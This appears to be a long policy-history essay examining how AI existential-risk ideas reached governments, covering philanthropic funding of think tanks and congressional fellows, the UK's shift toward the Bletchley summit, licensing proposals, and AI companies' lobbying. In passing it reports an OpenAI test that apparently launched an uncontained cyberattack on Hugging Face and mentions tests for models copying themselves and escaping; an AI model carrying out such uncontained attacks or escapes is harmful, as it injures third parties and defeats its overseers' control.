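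Matheny moved to the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND, the American policy research organisation, in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's support followed him. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the April 2023 gift as money for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the October gift the same way. Open Philanthropy gave a further $14 million for biosecurity, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

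The network's most direct claim of influence on a government decision comes from RAND. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The action was evidently Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, defended its part in the order by saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. That is a reasonable description of what think tanks do, but it doesn't establish whether RAND would have given the same advice with different donors, or how much influence Matheny meant by "informed."

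### The Horizon fellows and Politico's investigation

The Horizon Institute for Public Service drew much more criticism than CSET had. Horizon gives people with technical knowledge about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works, introduces them to government offices and think tanks, and pays them for a year or two if they match with one. Most fellows receive a base salary of $105,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay for staff in this way.

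In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on for help with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

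Critics objected that a donor with strong views about AI was paying people who might help write the law, and that few outsiders knew about it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress: "That is a conflict of interest." The money came from a foundation, Open Philanthropy, and not from an AI company, which weakens his point a little. But Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, is married to the president of Anthropic, so the foundation was never fully independent of AI companies. The critics Politico cited also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now.

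Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the fellowship independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that Horizon took no policy positions. He said that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and that some had chosen to study how to audit AI tools for equity. Horizon, he said, would not take money from anyone who wanted to use the fellowship to bring about specific policies. He answered the complaint about fellows from AI companies by saying that some former employees were quite critical of those companies because of what they had seen there.

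Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. This makes it unlikely that Horizon tells its fellows what to think. But a donor can still influence policy by choosing which kinds of expertise government can get for free. Most Horizon fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, the two technologies that Open Philanthropy considers most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

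Senators also had a part in this, because their offices chose whether to take a fellow. For at least two of those offices, Open Philanthropy was not the only outside source of AI expertise. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich and Rounds among the senators who took on AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Politico later reported that Microsoft and Google were indirectly paying for congressional AI fellows through that association, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

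In a later case, Senator Jim Banks's office had a Horizon fellow while it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

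Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, counted more than 50 placements and found that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can read these figures as evidence that the fellowship works, and critics as evidence that its influence lasts.

In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a broader version of the charge, accusing Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's claim because the gap was about as wide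 before most of the publicity began. In an edition of the survey from before ChatGPT's release, the figures were 78 and 35 per cent.

### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

In June 2023 the British government itself chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new Frontier AI Taskforce, which was to study the most capable general-purpose models. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views when they appointed him.

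Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) objected to one of his advisers, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and supporter of effective altruism. Christiano worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. At the time, he was also a technical adviser to the foundation and lived with Karnofsky, its executive director. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had become a government partner for the Bletchley summit. The government did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

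These ties are unusually close, and the government should have answered the question. But Christiano had also led a safety team at OpenAI, and few people had comparable experience, so a government with no connection to effective altruism might well have asked for his help. The taskforce's advisory board also included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a leading doctor. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a list of connections around the summit by the campaign group The Citizens, adds that the founders of the AI company DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First, the firm of Rishi Sunak's summit representative, Matt Clifford. That investment is better evidence of influence by companies than by a philanthropic network.

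### How licensing reached the Senate

Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing, or even building, an advanced AI model. The idea had several sources, including the lawyer Andrew Tutt's 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms". The article proposed an agency modeled on the one that approves medicines in the US, and it addressed harm from complex algorithms in general.

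At a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed with both and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Matheny, as head of RAND, also told senators that "we need a licensing regime", according to *Certified Safe* (2024).

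The best-known paper on licensing AI models, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), came out only in July. Researchers from think tanks and universities wrote it with staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and argued that the first might not be enough if a model could cause large-scale harm. They noted that aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already have similar systems. They also warned that licensing could place an excessive burden on developers of then-current models and might become justified only if the danger passed a high threshold.

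In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It proposed an independent body that would license companies and could audit them. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework covered sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and AI used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators therefore applied licensing, a remedy the existential-risk network favoured, to a problem that civil rights groups had made familiar.

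This history partly fits the second explanation. People from the network recommended licensing to senators, and the senators proposed it. But the July paper appeared two months after Altman's testimony, so Blumenthal cannot have first heard of the idea there. The solution was also less ready than Kingdon's theory would lead one to expect. The framework was only an outline, and as late as August 2024 *Certified Safe* stated that nobody had yet published a detailed scheme and assessed whether it would work. Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2024.

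Blumenthal's remarks at the May hearing also suggest that lawmakers had not yet taken in the extinction argument. He read out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then said Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

### What would prove influence

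The grants, placements and many of the personal ties are well documented. The claim that they changed what officials believed or did is an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

The case is plausible on general grounds. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, the policy field is coherent, the experts get involved at an early or technical stage, and they are credible and more united than their rivals. By 2023 the network clearly had access and was early, and ChatGPT had made AI prominent. A 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), attributes the community's influence to close-knit networks and shared jargon.

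The network was less united than this account suggests. Campos and Schiff describe long disputes over whether to work with AI companies or try to stop them, and whether to call for a pause in development.

Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum (as lukeprog) that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips. He was well placed to assess the network's work, but in doing so he was also judging the results of his own grants.

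Campos and Schiff note that effective altruists themselves insist on a harder test, asking what would have happened without the money. Effective altruists apply this test to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some condemn the grant for speeding up AI, while others defend it by arguing that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. The same question applies to the Senate fellows. Blumenthal might have hired someone with similar views, or heard the case for licensing from Altman anyway.

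Researchers could distinguish these possibilities through process tracing, which reconstructs a single decision step by step. At a minimum, a fellow must have arrived before the senator took up the position. Far stronger evidence would be drafts of the framework with dates and authors, emails in which staff took wording from a think tank, or interviews in which people from several offices independently gave the same account of who persuaded whom.

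Two comparisons in the public record do not support the case that the fellows were decisive. Hawley's office was not among those Lazzaro listed, yet he backed licensing as firmly as Blumenthal did. Heinrich, Rounds and Young all had fellows, but in the AI roadmap they published with Schumer in May 2024, they asked for at least $32 billion a year for research and innovation and did not propose licensing.

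Better evidence may come slowly. The public can start requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030, and those records may show what RAND contributed to the executive order. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and senators own their office papers, so the drafts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework may never become public.

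## The case that the events of 2022 and 2023 opened the way

Famous people had been warning governments about the end of humanity for years, without much result. The second explanation has trouble accounting for this, and the third starts from it. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". His speech led to no immediate action, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman's history of British AI policy. Four years later another British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put loss of human control on the agenda of an international summit.

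On this view, ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it made the difference by giving busy ministers a reason to deal with a danger they had always been able to put off. Someone who holds this view can accept that the expert network had prepared well and still think that governments would not have acted on its proposals without ChatGPT.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
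| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | The UK government publishes its "pro-innovation" white paper |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
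| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen reads from the statement to the European Parliament |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, which made it the fastest-growing app up to then. Anyone with a browser, including ministers and their advisers, could use it to draft a letter, explain a law or write a computer program. People had read about AlphaGo rather than used it, and it only played Go.

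The Future of Life Institute's letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). It also called for new AI regulators, certification and rules on liability for harm. No leading laboratory paused. Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped set off the AI boom of the 2010s, then left Google to speak freely about the risks, and said he had some regrets about his life's work.

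The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, put the message in a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence did not ask anyone to stop anything, which probably helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it after not signing the pause letter. It was also short enough for a politician to read aloud, as von der Leyen did in September. Bareis and colleagues treat her speech as a sign that the catastrophic narrative was already influencing policy. The speech is good evidence that a phrase could get from a campaign group to the European Parliament in fifteen weeks, but it is weaker evidence of influence on policy, because much of the AI Act already existed in draft.

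Some observers thought officials were overreacting. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, described the alarm as a familiar "tech panic" and advised policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the hysteria faded. Their essay criticizes the response to ChatGPT, but it fits this explanation quite well, since a panic can set an agenda.

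### How Britain changed course

The United Kingdom is the best test because its government published a full statement of AI policy midway through these events. In the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers declined to introduce new legislation at first. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles without legal force, including safety and fairness. They also thought it premature to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Existential risk appeared in a box about monitoring, as an example of "high impact but low probability" risks. Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk found even this mention encouraging.

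ChatGPT had been available for four months when the UK government published its white paper, so its release alone had not changed the government's mind. White papers take a long time to write, so this one may have reflected decisions made in 2022. But Sunak announced a summit on AI safety ten weeks later, and any explanation of the change has to fit within those ten weeks.

In the problem stream of Kingdon's three-stream model, British officials before 2023 had mostly associated AI with bias, opaque decisions and disruption to jobs. The 2021 National AI Strategy left catastrophic risks to a section near the end. In 2023 the warnings came from people ministers could not easily dismiss, including Hinton, who had given up a job to make them. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

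The idea of a summit was already in the policy stream. In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI had proposed a global meeting on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The idea returned five years later as a response to a different problem, much as the garbage can model would predict. Another idea was a public body with its own technical experts. In a June 2023 report, Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for a national laboratory to work with companies and other countries on safe AI. The government already had its own version under way, having announced £100 million in April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its original purpose was largely to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and spread the use of reliable AI. In June ministers turned it towards safety and put Ian Hogarth,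 who had signed the pause letter, in charge.

The politics were favourable. Sunak had been prime minister only since October 2022, had good connections in Silicon Valley, and wanted economic growth and a global role for Britain after Brexit. He could convene a summit without legislation. Few people at Westminster were pressing him to worry less about AI. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation".

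It is harder to say who joined the streams. Sunak had taken up the subject before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May, he and the three chief executives issued a joint statement about risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (The National, 2023). According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking when Sunak announced the summit and mentions the extinction statement as background. That statement may have strengthened Sunak's interest, but it cannot have started it, and the companies were involved in the decision from early on.

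Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. Her policy analysis emphasises ideas, and she suggests that the power to set the agenda for digital policy is becoming a distinct kind of power. The dates support her account, and Ritchie and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with spurring concern that the white paper's approach might not be enough. Their agreement adds some support because they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is part of the expert network, and might have been expected to credit that network instead.

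But the new model, the open letters and the executives' visit all came within about three months. A study of one country over such a short period cannot show whether the sense of crisis would have been enough without the visit.

The change also had limits. In *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Sunak read out the extinction statement and then called extinction "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. In February 2024 his government accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, but kept the white paper's approach for the time being. The crisis led Britain to create a new institution and take up a new subject in its diplomacy, but not to pass a new law on frontier AI.

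### What Bletchley covered

The UK government, as host, decided what the summit would discuss. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, it wrote that "we are at a crossroads in human history" and chose two categories of risk, misuse (such as help with biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and "the potential for mass automation" to existing international bodies and domestic policy, but said that this was not meant to minimise those risks.

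The division was sensible in one respect, because the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on AI. But officials cited the white paper as their example of how Britain was handling the excluded risks. The summit therefore addressed the newer fear, and the subjects that British legislators had discussed most since 2016 were left to a policy that many of them considered weak.

About 100 people attended the AI Safety Summit in 2023. The programme that the UK government published on 16 October included four roundtables on risks, three of them on catastrophic or existential subjects. The government published the chairs' conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

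| Roundtable | Chair | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people, and the danger will grow |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Developers should not rush safety tests, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but the evidence cannot rule it out for future ones |
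| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Governments should make better use of the rules and tools they already have |

The third roundtable's summary went furthest, raising the possibility of greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". Seven months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, a government had published a document that mentioned a pause, though Britain issued the summaries as the summit's chair and did not adopt them as policy.

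The fourth roundtable had to cover elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality in one session, and its list of topics did not include job losses. Its participants evidently knew which language was influential at Bletchley, because Schaake's summary called known AI systems "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its opening paragraphs call for action on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, and describe all these issues as "critically important". The declaration then names misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks of frontier AI, and singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It mentions employment as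 an area where AI is already used, but does not mention job losses.

The text therefore covered bias, but most of the practical follow-up concerned frontier AI. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, set out plans for governments to work together on testing models, and Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The summit also commissioned a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

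The Bletchley summit gave neither campaigners against extinction nor critics of the AI industry much reason to be satisfied. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals published beforehand, said the outcome would be adequate only if everyone present acknowledged the extinction risk and agreed in principle to limit the growth of frontier models. The summit met neither condition. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that the voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes it produced fell far short of the talk of a turning point for humanity. They also object that the summit focused on model capabilities and testing instead of on who controls the technology.

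The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, added promises from developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their most advanced systems tolerable. The interim version of Bengio's report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), gave officials a shared account of the evidence. Ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which named innovation and inclusivity as common goals alongside safety. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day.

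The policy window did not stay open long. Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that the British government then delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

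### ChatGPT and the death in Tempe

Under Birkland's definition, ChatGPT's release was not a focusing event. It was sudden and highly visible, but no disaster occurred, and the future harm people feared would fall on all of humanity rather than on a definable community. The open letters don't meet the definition either, because they were statements of opinion. Kingdon's looser meaning would cover ChatGPT, but it would also cover OpenAI's GPT-3, which astonished researchers in 2020 and drew little reaction from governments.

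A better defence is that ChatGPT gave officials evidence that the technology was further along than they had assumed, which made old warnings seem less remote. Hinton said he had once thought that AI more intelligent than people was decades away, but no longer thought so. The second Bletchley roundtable concluded that AI's abilities were far beyond what many had predicted a few years earlier. On this reading, the events of 2023 were more like the accumulation of experience that DeLeo and colleagues describe than like an oil spill.

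Even so, people could interpret ChatGPT as evidence of different dangers. Cheung's *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) mentions students who cheated, a lawyer who filed a brief citing invented cases, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI. Someone who saw only those early effects would have expected a summit on schools or jobs. The chatbot became a warning about extinction only because some people already had that interpretation ready.

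Institutions also interpreted the danger differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts and found that scientific and technical organisations mostly presented AI as a potential threat to all of humanity, while government texts more often described risks to national security or threats from adversaries. The sample is small and the researchers chose the texts themselves, but the pattern suggests that officials adapted the warnings to their own responsibilities.

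A death in Arizona five years earlier fits Birkland's definition far better. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. It was the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone.

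Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had questioned Elon Musk's call for AI rules the summer before, suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the crash. Uber halted all its tests and resumed them in Pittsburgh that December. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Congress passed no law on self-driving cars, and federal regulators did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until 2021.

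A death on a public road changed little, while a product launch that caused no deaths led to a summit. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) partly helps explain the difference. It advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis, including how they will describe it to the public. Drawing on case studies of crises, it identifies four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame it, who has the authority to respond, whether institutions already have ways to coordinate, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. These factors are broad enough to fit almost any outcome in hindsight, but they do distinguish the two cases.

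In Tempe, officials treated the death as a road accident involving an inattentive driver, which made it a matter for transport agencies. Authority was split between a state that had courted Uber and an investigating board that could only make recommendations. In 2023, Hinton and the others described a danger to everyone, which was a fitting subject for a head of government, and Sunak could set up a taskforce and invite other leaders on his own authority. Incentives were also unusually well aligned. Sunak wanted a leading role for Britain, the companies wanted to look responsible, and the declaration required very little of its signatories.

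The legislation pending at the time of the Tempe crash was also a poor fit for the problem. The main Senate bill, the AV START Act, would have let companies put many more self-driving cars on the road with exemptions from federal safety standards. Several Democrats were already delaying it before the crash because they thought it was too weak on safety. Herzberg's death gave them another argument, but they had no alternative bill ready to promote. Her death may well have helped stop the AV START Act, an effect that is easy to miss because it produced no new law.

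### The cyber incidents of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI test set off a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack had an identifiable victim, so if legislators respond to harm, it should have influenced them more than any open letter.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley responded by sending OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions as his subcommittee prepared to investigate. Hawley called the test, and the company's reported failure to contain the damage, "reckless". But people with knowledge of the talks said Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were acting on a bipartisan safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

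The attack led to an investigation of one company, while Coxon's warning led senators to draft general rules. This resembles 2023, when Hinton's resignation had more influence than any accident had. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the account of the senators' motives comes from unnamed sources, and Coxon resigned about two months after the attack, when Congress was already worried about companies losing control of their models. His warning might have had little effect in a quieter year.

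Other conditions were favourable. OpenAI was urging Congress to pass national safety rules, and Representative Bill Foster said that AI was often the main thing voters in his district talked to him about. But LaCasse thought the chance of Congress passing a safety law before the November elections might be remote. California had recently enacted two laws, one on independent assessment of frontier models and one on a register of AI auditors. Its legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

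## The case that AI companies steered which risks were discussed

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and signed the extinction statement six days later. Businesses rarely describe their own products as a threat to humanity. According to the fourth explanation, these companies had something to gain from doing so.

The argument is that rules on bias, privacy, copyright or false answers would have cost the companies money at once, because they applied to products already on sale, while rules on catastrophe would mostly apply to models that nobody had built yet. It also holds that warnings about such models made the technology sound powerful and its makers look responsible, and made their staff the obvious people for a minister to ask. If the warnings led to licensing, the argument goes, established companies could afford the paperwork more easily than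 small rivals.

Some of the best-known people to make this charge came from the industry. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team, accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of corporate lobbying. Meta also had a commercial interest in the question, because it was giving its models away.

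A milder version of the argument allows that everyone involved was sincere. In a commentary on the Bletchley summit, the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch suggested that well-meaning technologists would naturally prefer the newest technology to "duller – but more immediate – harms". In a related complaint, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), from civil society groups at the summit, warned that treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on AI could concentrate still more power in the technology industry.

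In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh make the case using Kingdon's multiple streams framework. They find that large technology companies act within and across all the streams, and they add a technology stream that those companies dominate. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they go further and treat the companies as a new kind of policy entrepreneur. This account describes the companies' reach well, but their presence in every stream does not show which decisions they affected.

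### Altman before the Senate

The best-known example is Sam Altman's testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. He asked for licensing of models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked for a concrete plan, Altman proposed several tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild.

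Altman was more reassuring about products already in use. He said their benefits "vastly outweigh the risks" and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". In his written answers to senators that June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he added that many existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products. This position, with new rules for future models and existing law for current ones, fits the fourth explanation well.

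The rest of the exchange fits this case less well, because Altman passed up two good opportunities to direct senators towards extinction. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised extinction by quoting an old warning of Altman's, and Altman replied about jobs (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Altman was more specific about elections, calling the power of models to manipulate voters one of his greatest concerns.

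IBM's Christina Montgomery listed bias among the first questions Congress should ask, and proposed that companies test high-risk uses of AI for it and report the results. But she opposed "regulating the technology itself". Her plan would have put much of the burden on those who used AI for risky purposes, who would often be IBM's customers. The companies did not all emphasise the same risk, but each proposed rules it could accept.

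Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately with senators and "helping to guide what we're going to do". There is no transcript of those meetings.

### Leach's study of six hearings

That hearing was the first of six on the oversight of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
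|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | OpenAI, IBM, Gary Marcus |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Anthropic, computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislation | Nvidia, Microsoft, law professor Woodrow Hartzog |
| 10 January 2024 | Journalism | Two media trade associations, Condé Nast, journalism professor Jeff Jarvis |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | Three AI companies, New Hampshire's secretary of state |
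| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Former OpenAI and Google staff, a former OpenAI board member, a policy researcher |

Eight of the 21 participants on Leach's list were serving executives of technology companies. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she reaches a majority only by adding academics with business ties and people who had left the industry, some of them to criticize it. It is more striking that the subcommittee heard from no trade union or civil rights organisation, the groups most likely to have pressed the labour and bias framings.

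Leach grouped passages of testimony into themes and found three ideas that company witnesses repeated and senators took up. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second was that nobody could stop it. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies were building AI that carried American values, so heavy regulation would help China.

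Participants used these ideas to dismiss alternatives. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake detection company, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Leach argues that such talk made slowing AI down seem impossible or even unpatriotic, and that harms such as discrimination and energy use received little attention as a result.

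Her evidence that the ideas were present is good. It is weaker on how common they were, because she gives examples rather than counts, and weaker still on who influenced whom. She quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" and Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke in May and Dally in September. Blumenthal had also mentioned curing cancer in his opening remarks in May, before any company witness had spoken. The senators may have picked up these ideas in private meetings or from newspapers.

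Leach's three ideas are innovation framing, competition framing and a belief that AI is inevitable. None of them is existential risk, so her study supports the claim that companies helped narrow the discussion, but not the claim that they did it by talking about extinction.

### Closed forums and voluntary promises

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held a separate series of nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. The first, on 13 September, brought in Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. More than 60 senators attended, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). VentureBeat reported that Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another while senators "just listen". He closed the forum to the press and the public. Some senators objected to the secrecy and to being unable to ask questions. Josh Hawley called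 the forum a cocktail party for big tech and did not attend.

The guest list was broader than it looked in the photographs. German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, also attended. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests across the series, including people from unions and civil society. One forum dealt with work and another with "doomsday scenarios". After the first forum, Schumer named protection against bias and education for workers among the points of agreement. So the other risks stayed on the agenda, even though the format was very company-friendly and gave chief executives a long private hearing with most of the Senate.

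By then the White House had reached an agreement with the industry. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about dangers, and help users recognise AI-generated content. They also promised to research bias and privacy. Eight more companies joined in September.

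Two details of the agreement favour the critics. Its promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available, which exempted GPT-4 and its competitors, and it set no penalties. But the companies said they would keep their promises until regulation covering much the same ground came into force, which at least implied that regulation would come.

### OpenAI and Mistral in Brussels

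Evidence of private lobbying is better in the European Union, because journalists can request the European Commission's records. Perrigo (2023) used these records in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* to compare OpenAI's private requests with Altman's public calls for regulation.

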